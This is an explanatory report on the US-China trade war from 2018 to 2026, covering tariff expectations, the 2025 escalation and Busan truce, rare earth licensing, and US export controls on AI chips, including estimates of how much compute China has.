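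The team then compared American imports of each product from China with American imports from other countries and with European imports from China. This controls for changes in American demand that affected all suppliers and changes in Chinese supply that affected all buyers. Before the trade war, imports of the products that would later face the largest tariff increases did not fall relative to others, so firms apparently did not anticipate it. By mid-2020, a product whose tariff had risen 10 percentage points more than another's had lost about 22% more of its imports from China. By mid-2024, the difference was about 35%.

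Most of the tariffs did not change between 2020 and 2024, so the continued fall in imports could mean that firms were adjusting slowly or that they were losing hope of lower tariffs. The team built a model of exporting firms to tell these apart. When firms in the model always expected the trade war to end the following year, imports levelled off after 2020. When firms expected it to be permanent, imports kept falling steeply. The team then found the yearly probabilities of the trade war ending that made the model match the actual pattern.

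In the model, American tariffs on China are in one of three states: normal rates, Smoot-Hawley rates or trade-war rates. The chance of moving to another state next year depends only on the current state, though the team lets these chances change over time. Each year below runs from July to June and is named for the year in which it ends.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
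| Chance of returning to normal tariffs the next year | 74.5% | 71.6% | 34.8% | 29.7% | 20.8% |
| Average tariff expected in future | 7.2% | 7.3% | 9.8% | 10.4% | 11.9% |

The expected length of the trade war, calculated as 1 divided by the yearly chance of peace, rose from 1.4 years in 2020 to 4.8 years in 2023. The 2023 chance is sensitive to the method. An earlier version of the paper, *Trade War and Peace* (Alessandria, Khan and colleagues, 2024), put it at 26%. In the University of Rochester's *Why the US-China trade war could last another five years*, Alessandria put the chance of peace in 2025 at 17%. Both versions of the paper show a large fall in the chance of peace after 2020.

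### Why expected tariffs rose under Biden

The average expected tariff fell by 5.3 percentage points under Trump, who raised actual tariffs by 17.1 points, and rose by 4.6 points under Biden, who mostly left them alone. The average covers all future years but gives later ones less weight, at an interest rate of 4%. A simplified case shows how expectations can outweigh today's rate. Suppose the normal tariff is 3%, the trade-war tariff is 20%, and peace lasts forever once it comes. If p is the yearly chance of peace, then:

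expected tariff = 3% + 17% × 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + p)

The result is 3.9% when p is 71.6% and 5.7% when p is 20.8%, although firms pay 20% today in both cases. The published figures are higher mainly because the full model includes a chance of about 14% each year that the trade war restarts.

The fall in expected tariffs under Trump has another cause. Before the trade war, the model gives a 13.6% yearly chance that China would again face Smoot-Hawley rates, which are on average higher than the trade-war rates. The team assumes that this chance fell to zero in 2019, because imports of the products with the most to lose from Smoot-Hawley rates began to grow relative to others that year. This is a strong assumption, because a bill to end China's normal trade status was before Congress in 2023. If firms took the bill seriously, expected tariffs fell by less than 5.3 points under Trump. The increase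 under Biden is better supported because it follows from the declining chance of peace, though the earlier version put it at 3.3 points.

The model also assumes that the trade war came as a complete surprise, that all firms have the same beliefs about policy, and that each year they expect the current probabilities to last forever. Anything else that pushed American buyers away from the most heavily taxed Chinese goods, such as a general wish to depend less on China, could look like pessimism about tariffs. A firm that moved its final assembly to Vietnam would look like one that had given up on the American market.

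It is also hard to say which event changed firms' minds. Alessandria attributes the change to Biden keeping Trump's tariffs, which people had thought were a bargaining tactic or would end with Trump's presidency. But the estimated chance of peace halved in the year to June 2021, which included the election, Biden's first five months and the news that China had missed its first purchase targets, and annual estimates cannot separate the effects of these events. The model also has no state for tariffs far above the 2018–19 level, which arrived in 2025.

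In the model, firms' beliefs also affect trade even when tariffs are identical. If the trade war continued indefinitely while firms kept thinking it had a 21% yearly chance of ending, American imports from China would settle about 39% below their old level. If firms had believed from the start that it was permanent, imports would have fallen about 53%. Hopes of a settlement therefore kept some firms in the market. Washington weakened those hopes by keeping the tariffs for years as leverage, and as Chinese firms left the American market, it had fewer sales to threaten.

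Firms can be just as slow to believe in lower tariffs. In 1980 the United States gave China normal tariff rates, which the president had to renew every year. Ronald Reagan had campaigned on closer ties with Taiwan, and Chinese firms invested cautiously until relations improved in the mid-1980s. Five years after the tariff cut, trade had responded to it about as strongly as it had responded to the trade war by 2024. By 2001, when China joined the WTO, the response to the cut had more than doubled.

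## The 2025 US–China escalation and the Busan truce

The Phase One agreement left both governments free to raise tariffs again, and Trump did so within two weeks of returning to office in January 2025. By mid-April each country was charging tariffs of more than 100% on most of the other's goods. The two governments agreed to a pause in May, restored it in June after each had accused the other of breaking it, and escalated again in the autumn before agreeing to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Over the year they came to rely less on taxing each other's exports and more on withholding goods that the other's factories needed.

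### Three-digit tariffs in April

The table follows the World Economic Forum's *US-China Trade Policy Timeline 2025*. Trump justified the first tariff by saying China had not done enough to stop the trade in the synthetic opioid fentanyl and the chemicals used to make it.

| American step | Chinese answer |
|---|---|
| 1 February: 10% "fentanyl" tariff on all Chinese goods | 4 February: 10–15% on coal, gas, oil, farm machinery and some vehicles |
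| 4 March: fentanyl tariff raised to 20% | 4 March: 10–15% on farm goods |
| 2 April: added a "reciprocal" tariff of 34% | 4 April: 34% on American goods, and licences for exports of seven rare earths |
| 8 April: reciprocal tariff raised to 84% | 9 April: 84% |
| 9 April: raised to 125% | 11 April: 125% |

The last three rounds took nine days, compared with eighteen months for the six rounds of 2018–19. Including older tariffs, the average rate peaked at about 164% on Chinese goods and 146% on American ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026). These averages don't account for exemptions, such as the one Trump granted for chips and electronics on 11 April.

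Trump's order of 2 April let him raise the tariff rate on any country that retaliated and lower it for any that came to terms. He used both powers on 9 April in a second order, *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates To Reflect Trading Partner Retaliation and Alignment* (2025). It raised China's rate because China had retaliated, and it suspended the higher rates on other countries for 90 days because more than 75 of them had asked to negotiate. Most governments refrained from retaliating, and Gopinath and Neiman describe China as the important exception.

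Further tariff increases would have stopped few additional shipments, because a 125% duty already prices most goods out of the market. The tariffs also did not isolate China, whose firms were finding other buyers. China's exports to the United States were 35% lower in May than a year earlier, but its total exports were 4.8% higher, as AP News reported in *China says its exports to the US fell 35% in May* (2025).

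### The Geneva pause

American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May and published their terms on the 12th. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), each government cancelled the 91 points that had raised its tariff from 34% to 125%, suspended another 24 points for 90 days, and kept the remaining 10. If the talks failed, the rate would go back to 34% instead of 125%, which made failure less dangerous. The United States also kept its 20% fentanyl tariff. Average rates fell to about 49% on Chinese goods and 31% on American ones.

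China also promised to suspend or remove the "non-tariff countermeasures taken against the United States" since 2 April. The wording did not settle whether this included its rare earth controls, because China required licences for exports to every country and could deny that the rule was aimed at the United States. The United States made no promise about its export controls. Within three weeks, each government had accused the other of violating the Geneva agreement, largely over these two issues.

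### Why rare earth licences hurt within weeks

Since 4 April, Chinese exporters had needed a licence to ship seven medium and heavy rare earths, their compounds, or magnets containing them, and they had to name the final user. The rule could block a shipment of magnets entirely without adding to their price.

Suppose a $40,000 car contains $100 of Chinese magnets. A 125% tariff on the magnets adds $125 to the cost of the car. The carmaker would pay that, but it cannot finish the car without the magnets. Cars use them in many small parts, including wipers, seats and audio systems.

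Buyers of rare-earth magnets had few suppliers outside China. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025), China refines 91% of the rare earths used in magnets and makes 94% of the strongest common type of magnet. Newly announced mines outside China take about eight years to open. After 2018, American importers of toys or furniture could turn to Vietnam or Mexico, but motor manufacturers could not do that with magnets.

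China exported 1,238 tonnes of rare earth magnets in May, 74% less than a year earlier and the lowest monthly figure since February 2020, GDN Online reported from customs data. Exports fell further than the rule required. Only magnets containing certain heavy rare earths needed a licence, but all rare earth magnets share one customs code. *Rare earth permanent magnets exports in May 2025* (2025), by the Chinese metals-data firm SMM, explains that customs officers held shipments while they checked them.

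In June, the European car-parts association CLEPA reported in *Urgent action needed as China's export restrictions on rare earths* that several production lines and plants had shut. Its members and their suppliers had filed hundreds of licence applications since early April, and China had approved about a quarter. Some Chinese officials had asked for commercially sensitive technical information, and procedures differed between provinces.

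Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said a shortage of rare earth materials had idled the company's Chicago factory for a week in May (Naughton and Miller, 2025, *Ford CEO says rare earth supply is 'day to day'*). The stoppage probably did less damage than it sounds, because Ford had moved forward a shutdown it was already planning, according to Argus Media's *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant*. There is strong evidence that some factories stopped within about two months, but no good estimate of how much output was lost in total.

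### Controls that reached third countries

Unlike a tariff on one country's goods, China's licensing applied to exports to every country. A rule limited to American buyers would have been easy to evade, since a German or Indian firm could have bought magnets and resold them. Requiring licences for every country closed that route but also harmed countries that had not raised tariffs. The European Union buys 98% of its rare earth magnets from China, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). Even after China began approving more licences in June, goods that passed through third countries such as India took longer.

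Europe therefore had a stake in a dispute it could not settle. StratNews Global reported that in September, after the United States and the EU had both made deals with China, the European business chamber in China said officials had approved less than a quarter of some 140 applications it was involved with. Firms probably go to the chamber mostly when they have trouble, so its cases may overstate the problem. Total magnet exports, including those to Europe, had risen sharply since June.

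### New restrictions and the June repair

On 12 May, the day of the Geneva statement, the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export rules. It later softened the wording, but China's commerce ministry said the guidance still violated the Geneva consensus, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). The Washington think tank CSIS writes in *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* that China then stopped rare earth exports entirely. However, China still exported 1,238 tonnes of rare earth magnets in May.

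The United States responded by withholding goods too. It sent companies letters requiring licences to sell China chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics, and suspended existing licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. Ethane has no obvious military use, and CSIS considers all these measures bargaining chips. On 30 May Trump accused China of violating the Geneva deal. On 2 June China made the same accusation against the United States, citing the chip guidance, the software ban and American plans to revoke Chinese students' visas (Bodeen 2025, *China slams US for 'exacerbating the uncertainty'*).

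Negotiators agreed on a framework in London on 10 June and confirmed its details on 26 June. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US-China Deal Signed to Ease Respective Export Controls, Lutnick Says* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China would deliver rare earths first and the United States would then remove its countermeasures. China's ministry said only that it would approve applications that met the legal conditions and that the United States would "correspondingly" cancel its restrictions. Both governments described the arrangement as carrying out the Geneva agreement or the London framework, so neither had to announce a concession. CSIS also reports that the United States allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 AI chip and at least implicitly agreed not to issue new export controls on China.

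The repair did not change the licensing system. *China's rare earths are flowing again, but not freely* (Amann, Piovaccari and colleagues, 2025) reported that approvals for European suppliers had risen from 25% to 60% and that the industry's "full panic" was over. A European official said China was approving the "bare minimum" needed to keep factories running. Applications for American users moved more slowly, and Dexter, an American magnet maker with defence customers, had received 5 of the 180 licences it had sought.

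A promise to issue licences is harder to monitor than a promise to cut a tariff. A tariff cut applies to every shipment from a fixed date, and importers notice at once if customs officers ignore it. Officials can delay licences without announcing it, and can explain a particular delay by saying the application was incomplete. China could therefore broadly keep to the June deal while deciding, week by week, how much pressure to apply.

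In August the governments extended the tariff pause by 90 days, to 10 November, under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025).

### The Affiliates Rule and the October controls

The second escalation began on 29 September, about two weeks after talks in Madrid, with the US Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule. The department's Entity List names foreign organisations that companies may not supply with controlled American goods without a licence. The rule extended these restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations. It was meant to stop listed firms from buying through subsidiaries, and it matched a rule that the US Treasury already used for sanctions. It reached about 20,000 Chinese companies, according to Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms* (2025).

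The rule also quickly affected Europe. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips, belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia, and China barred Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting.

On 9 October China announced much broader controls, adding five rare earths to the seven it already licensed and also covering processing equipment and battery materials. From 1 December, a company outside China would need a Chinese licence to trade a foreign-made product if Chinese rare earth materials made up more than 0.1% of its value, or if it was made with Chinese rare earth technology. CSIS compares this to the rule under which the US claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology.

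The new system closed two gaps in April's controls. Those controls covered magnets but not the motors and machines containing them, so foreign factories could still ship Chinese magnets to the United States inside finished goods. In 2025 the United States imported about 450,000 electric cars, more than half of them from Mexico. Manufacturers had also begun to replace the restricted rare earths with holmium, one of five elements China now added to the controls. Each government could therefore describe its own autumn rule as closing a loophole, while the other saw it as an escalation.

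China's Ministry of Commerce, MOFCOM, called the controls a normal refinement of its laws and said it would approve all compliant exports for civilian use. But in the same statement it complained of several American measures in the 20 days after Madrid, including the Affiliates Rule and new port fees on Chinese ships. Controls this detailed would be hard to draft in the ten days after the Affiliates Rule, so China had probably prepared them earlier and used the rule as the occasion to announce them.

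On 10 October Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff from 1 November and export controls on critical software. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said Washington had asked for a phone call and Beijing had deferred it, according to Deccan Herald's *Fentanyl, rare earths, tariffs*. On 14 October both countries began charging port fees on each other's ships.

Most of the autumn measures had not taken effect when the talks began. In April, each tariff increase had taken effect within days, but the tariff threatened in October was set to start three weeks later, and China's most far-reaching rule more than seven weeks later. Negotiators settled most of the terms in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and Xi confirmed them in Busan two days before the American tariff was due.

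### What each side suspended and kept

Most of the terms took effect on 10 November 2025, and the main suspensions were to expire on 10 November 2026.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 10 points of the 20% fentanyl tariff | The March tariffs on farm goods; 31 American firms from its export control list and 10 from its list of "unreliable" entities |
| Suspended for a year | 24 points of the reciprocal tariff; the Affiliates Rule; port fees | 24 points of its matching tariff; the controls of 9 October; port fees; a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (until 27 November 2026) |
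| Kept | 10% reciprocal tariff; 10% fentanyl tariff; Section 301 tariffs; existing chip export controls | 10% tariff on American goods; April's licences for seven rare earths; licences for gallium, germanium and antimony |

Trump also dropped the 100% tariff. The Congressional Research Service puts the average American tariff on Chinese goods after the deal at about 39%. Trump's figure was 47%, down from 57%, but both calculations give a cut of 10 points. Six days before the Busan meeting, Greer's office had opened an investigation into whether China had carried out the Phase One agreement, and that investigation stayed open.

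### Two accounts of one deal

After Geneva the governments had issued a joint statement, but after Busan each published its own list. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) credited China with several promises that are missing from MOFCOM's account of the Kuala Lumpur talks:

- It would buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. MOFCOM mentioned only "expanding agricultural product trade".
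- It would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. The White House called this the "de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023.
- It would allow Nexperia's Chinese plants to resume exports.
- It would end its investigations of American chip companies.

MOFCOM, in turn, mentioned American commitments on investment and a promise to resolve the TikTok dispute, neither of which is on the White House list. It described the core of the deal as three exchanges, on tariffs, export controls and port fees, in which China matched an American step.

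Huld and Zhou (2025), in *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting*, compared each item on the White House list with Chinese announcements. China had confirmed every American concession but only some of its own. By 10 November it had published notices suspending the October controls and removing the farm tariffs. It had not confirmed the soybean tonnages or the end of the chip investigations, and April's rare earth controls remained in force. The general licences on the list were at least plausible, because MOFCOM had said in October that it was considering them.

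An unconfirmed promise can cause trouble later. Trump ended the 2019 Osaka pause over farm purchases that no published text specified. This time the soybean figures were public, though only one of the two governments had published them.

### Why both governments stepped back

One explanation is that each country had learned how much the other could hurt it. Both suspended their harshest measures twice, and the exchanges at Busan were close to symmetrical. The autumn escalation stopped before either side had raised a tariff, which fits Fearon's idea that fighting reveals how much pain the other side will accept. But Washington issued the Affiliates Rule only three months after the two countries repaired their truce in June, so either the lesson was soon forgotten or American officials did not expect China to treat the rule as an escalation.

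A second explanation is that China's control of rare earths forced the United States to retreat. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths* says China's leverage "blunted" Trump's trade policy. The June deal is weak evidence for this, because Washington had imposed the software and ethane restrictions mainly to have something to trade and lost little by lifting them. The Affiliates Rule is better evidence, since the United States had adopted it to make existing security controls work and suspended it six weeks later. CSIS says American officials had never before treated export controls as bargaining chips, and that since Busan they have effectively paused all new ones that could affect China.

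China has shown less restraint, at least towards third countries. In January 2026 it imposed export controls on Japan. According to CSIS, its exports of controlled products to Japan fell by 43% in the first two months, and its rare earth shipments fell by 78%.

Yet the United States did not retreat on everything. Its average tariff on Chinese goods after Busan was about the same as in March 2025 and twice the 2019 level. China also gave up a system of controls that could have hurt American industry far more than the April licences had. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure counts the full value of all goods that depend on the materials, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Nobody outside the two governments can tell how much the threat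 of a 100% tariff contributed to China's decision, but Washington probably would not have suspended the Affiliates Rule so soon without the October controls.

The third explanation, that both sides wanted time to reduce their dependence on each other, fits the terms best. Almost every important concession was temporary, and China kept its licensing offices open. Both countries were also looking for alternatives. After the United States cut off chip-design software for a few weeks, China moved funding to its own software companies and kept up the effort when sales resumed. In the ten days before Busan, Trump signed agreements on critical minerals with Australia, Japan, Malaysia and Thailand.

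A year does little to reduce the United States' dependence on Chinese magnets. The IEA expects that existing plants outside China, even with their planned expansions, will meet about a quarter of the rest of the world's need for rare earth refining in 2035 and less than a fifth of its need for magnet production. Stockpiling is much quicker, and the IEA estimates that storing a year's worth of exposed imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million. But China can limit stockpiling through its export licences. Its total magnet exports had recovered to 5,238 tonnes a month by the spring of 2026, according to S&P Global, while its shipments to the United States in the year to April 2026 were 22% lower than in the year before.

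The truce may also slow the search for other suppliers. Analysts told S&P Global that easier trade with China could lower prices and undermine billions of dollars of investment in higher-cost mines and magnet factories elsewhere. Those projects need buyers who will pay more for a secure supply, and buyers are less willing to do so while Chinese magnets arrive on time.

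## US export controls on AI chips, 2022–26

In October 2025, China claimed authority over foreign goods containing its rare earths, a method the United States had used against Chinese buyers of chips for three years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the US Commerce Department's export controls, restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. American officials described the restrictions as security measures and kept them out of trade talks. In 2025 the Trump administration began to relax some of the restrictions in return for concessions or fees. It tightened them again in November 2026, two days before Trump arrived in China for a summit.

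### What the October 2022 rules restricted

Before 2022, the United States mostly tried to stay a generation or two ahead of China in important technologies and aimed its toughest restrictions at particular firms such as Huawei. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) describes how the Biden administration dropped that approach. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the country would now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

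The rules required licences for chips above a set performance level and for computers containing them. They also covered goods meant for Chinese supercomputers or for making advanced chips in China, according to Converge Digest. They applied to civilian as well as military buyers. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* explains that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives its armed forces access to the best commercial technology, so a ban on military buyers alone would have achieved little.

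Most of the restricted chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs its H100 chip in California, for example, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan. BIS can still restrict the sale of such chips to China through the foreign direct product rule, which gives it authority over foreign-made items produced with certain American technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories everywhere use some American tools, so the rule covers nearly every advanced chip, whoever designed it. CSIS reports that BIS claimed authority over the Dutch firm ASML's chipmaking machines on the same basis until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls.

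### Gaps and tightenings, 2022–25

A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its processing and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon avoided the requirement by cutting the connection speed of its A100 chip from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises BIS for relying on connection speed and for underestimating how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that the Chinese firm SMIC had made at 7 nanometres, a denser generation of chipmaking than the 14 to 16 nanometres at which BIS had tried to hold China.

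BIS closed some of these gaps in October 2023 by changing its performance limits. It also required licences for shipments to 43 more countries, to stop Chinese subsidiaries and middlemen from buying there, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study comparing the chip controls with Cold War export controls. In December 2024 it extended the controls to 24 types of chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. The same package put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The United States added about 10 Chinese companies a year to that list between 2014 and 2018, and 264 in 2024.

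The Biden administration's last step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licences and controlled exports of the weights of some AI models. Chip firms and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

### The H20 and the design software

Nvidia had built another chip, the H20, to stay within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China, which cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, according to ITIF (2025). In August it let Nvidia and its rival AMD resume sales of such chips if they gave the government 15% of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. Security experts and officials from Trump's first administration called the decision "a strategic misstep" in a letter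 that Phenomenal World (2025) quotes.

The H20 was the same chip in August as in April, but in between China had slowed its rare earth exports and American factories had begun to run short. *Hard Then, Harder Now* notes reports that Washington allowed the H20 and other sales in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals. If those reports are right, officials justified the H20 ban on security grounds and then traded it away.

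The cut-off of chip-design software had much less to do with security from the start. Engineers use this software to lay out and test the billions of transistors on a chip before a factory makes it. BIS stopped sales of the software to China in May 2025 and lifted the restriction within weeks, but Beijing went on funding Chinese alternatives. CSIS reports this but does not say how much Beijing spent, so the size of the effect is unknown.

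Beijing persisted because the ban had made it risky for Chinese chip designers to rely on American tools. Until May, they could simply buy these tools, which were the best available. Afterwards, they had to consider that they might lose them halfway through a project. Lifting the ban did not remove that risk, just as American importers kept leaving Chinese suppliers after 2020 although tariffs had stopped rising.

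### Licences without many sales

In December 2025, weeks after the Busan truce, Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained barred. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time of the deal, told Congress a year later that Trump had first asked for 50%, Huang had offered 15%, and Trump had decided on 25%, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026).

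The government collects the fee as a 25% tariff when chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips probably take this detour because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The fee does not make the chips less useful to a foreign army, and it gives the government a financial interest in granting export licences.

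A rule in January 2026 replaced the general ban on H200 sales to China with case-by-case review and capped Chinese purchases at half the number sold in the United States. By November BIS had licensed nearly 580,000 H200s, but few had reached China. In July an official told Congress that Nvidia had exported "very few". In August Nvidia reported its first sales, worth less than 1% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter, and a $400 million write-down on unsold H200s. Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the chips to China and had no plans to resume.

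Most of the restraint came from Beijing. Chinese officials first blocked H200 imports and then admitted them in small batches. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each large buyer had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne carried a Reuters report that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. A large buyer in Singapore paid about $34,000 per chip for Nvidia servers, and at that price 600,000 chips would cost about $20 billion. The $2.4 billion recorded in the accounts would pay for only about 70,000.

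By autumn 2026, the Chinese government was limiting H200 sales more than the US government was, which reduced what Washington could get in return for allowing them.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally use banned chips by renting them in a data centre abroad, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was Chinese. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over such remote access (see Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). BIS instead used its existing powers to regulate the chips that go into the data centre rather than the rental service.

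The new rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts:

- Anyone shipping advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China, or to their subsidiaries.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence unless the buyer is an American company.
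- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.
- BIS formally withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

BIS set the threshold for "large amounts" at 12 million points of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. Operators must count linked data centres together, so they cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several sites. Those already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

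According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS issued it. The rule was also a diplomatic matter because it ended the effective pause on new controls affecting China that had followed the Busan truce.

Beijing objected the next day. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry named a measure or a date, so China could still carry out the threat or drop it without much political damage. According to CSIS, the United States had promised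 in June 2025, at least implicitly, to issue no new export controls on China. The rule broke that promise if the promise still applied, but outsiders cannot judge whether it did.

### How much compute the controls kept from China

Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same processing power. The research group Epoch AI has estimated how many chips smugglers brought to China and, separately, how many chips Chinese firms own openly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates all the compute Chinese firms can use, including chips they rent abroad.

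| What the estimate covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese firms owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones (Epoch AI) | Just over 5% of leading AI compute worldwide |
| Chips smuggled to China through 2025 (Epoch AI) | 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000–1.6 million), about 3% of compute worldwide |
| All compute available to China, rented chips included (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8–4.8 million), about an eighth of compute worldwide |
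| American compute relative to Chinese (Phillips-Robins and Tan) | Between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 |

The estimates are roughly consistent. Owned and smuggled chips add up to about 8% of the world's compute, which leaves about 4% for rentals. A second ChinaTalk analysis worked backwards from what Chinese companies seem to need and also arrived at about 2.8 million, though its author called the method partly guesswork.

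It is harder to say how much of this gap the controls caused, because American technology companies also spend far more on data centres. The best evidence comes from Chinese production. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei is on course to produce about a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. They expect export controls to keep it from catching up by 2030, because the controls limit the main ways it could increase production. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the compute of the largest American one. China has abundant energy, so its shortage is mostly of good chips.

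The gap between American and Chinese AI models is much smaller than the gap in compute. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Chinese developers can learn from published research and train on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, which American firms are now trying to stop. A shortage of compute also limits how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments its researchers can run, which comparisons of the best models don't measure.

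Controls on chips also take years to have their full effect. Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the 2023 rules. As these chips wear out or become obsolete, Chinese developers will depend more on domestic, smuggled and rented ones. China's lag in AI models may therefore grow even if BIS adds no new rules.

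### Smuggling and rental

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI started from indictments and press investigations, which point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then allowed for undetected smuggling. An earlier study by the think tank CNAS (2025) used a similar method for 2024 alone. Its median estimate was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

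According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but the two customs services may also have classified the same shipments differently. Using shipping documents, the research group C4ADS (2026) found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian discrepancy.

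Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of smuggling, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for $4.6 billion and rented servers to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026). When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. BIS put the company on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new licences, less than a third of the number of chips Megaspeed imported.

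Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's compute. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* indirectly supports that figure. It projects that American compute will be 6 times what Chinese firms can use in 2027, or 12 times if the United States stops smuggling and uncontrolled rental and withdraws the H200 licences. The doubled ratio implies that smuggling, uncontrolled rental and licensed H200s would together provide about half of the compute Chinese firms could use in 2027.

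Chinese firms' rental of foreign compute was growing fastest. In October 2026, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that they would rent about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2027 forecast, which predates the November rule, equals ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China has. Data centres are easier to find than smuggled chips, so BIS has a better chance of limiting rental than smuggling, provided it has the staff to check who the customers are.

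### Did the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. CSIS argues that the controls won over Chinese companies and research institutes that had been less committed to this goal, because they could no longer count on American supplies. Continued funding for design software is one sign of this, and Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s is a stronger one, since its own AI firms wanted them. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect Chinese suppliers to take 90% of domestic sales.

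A large share of the home market is weak evidence of technical progress, however. If Nvidia cannot sell in China, Huawei's share rises even if its chips do not improve. David Feith, a former US official, cites data showing that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He says Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lags Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

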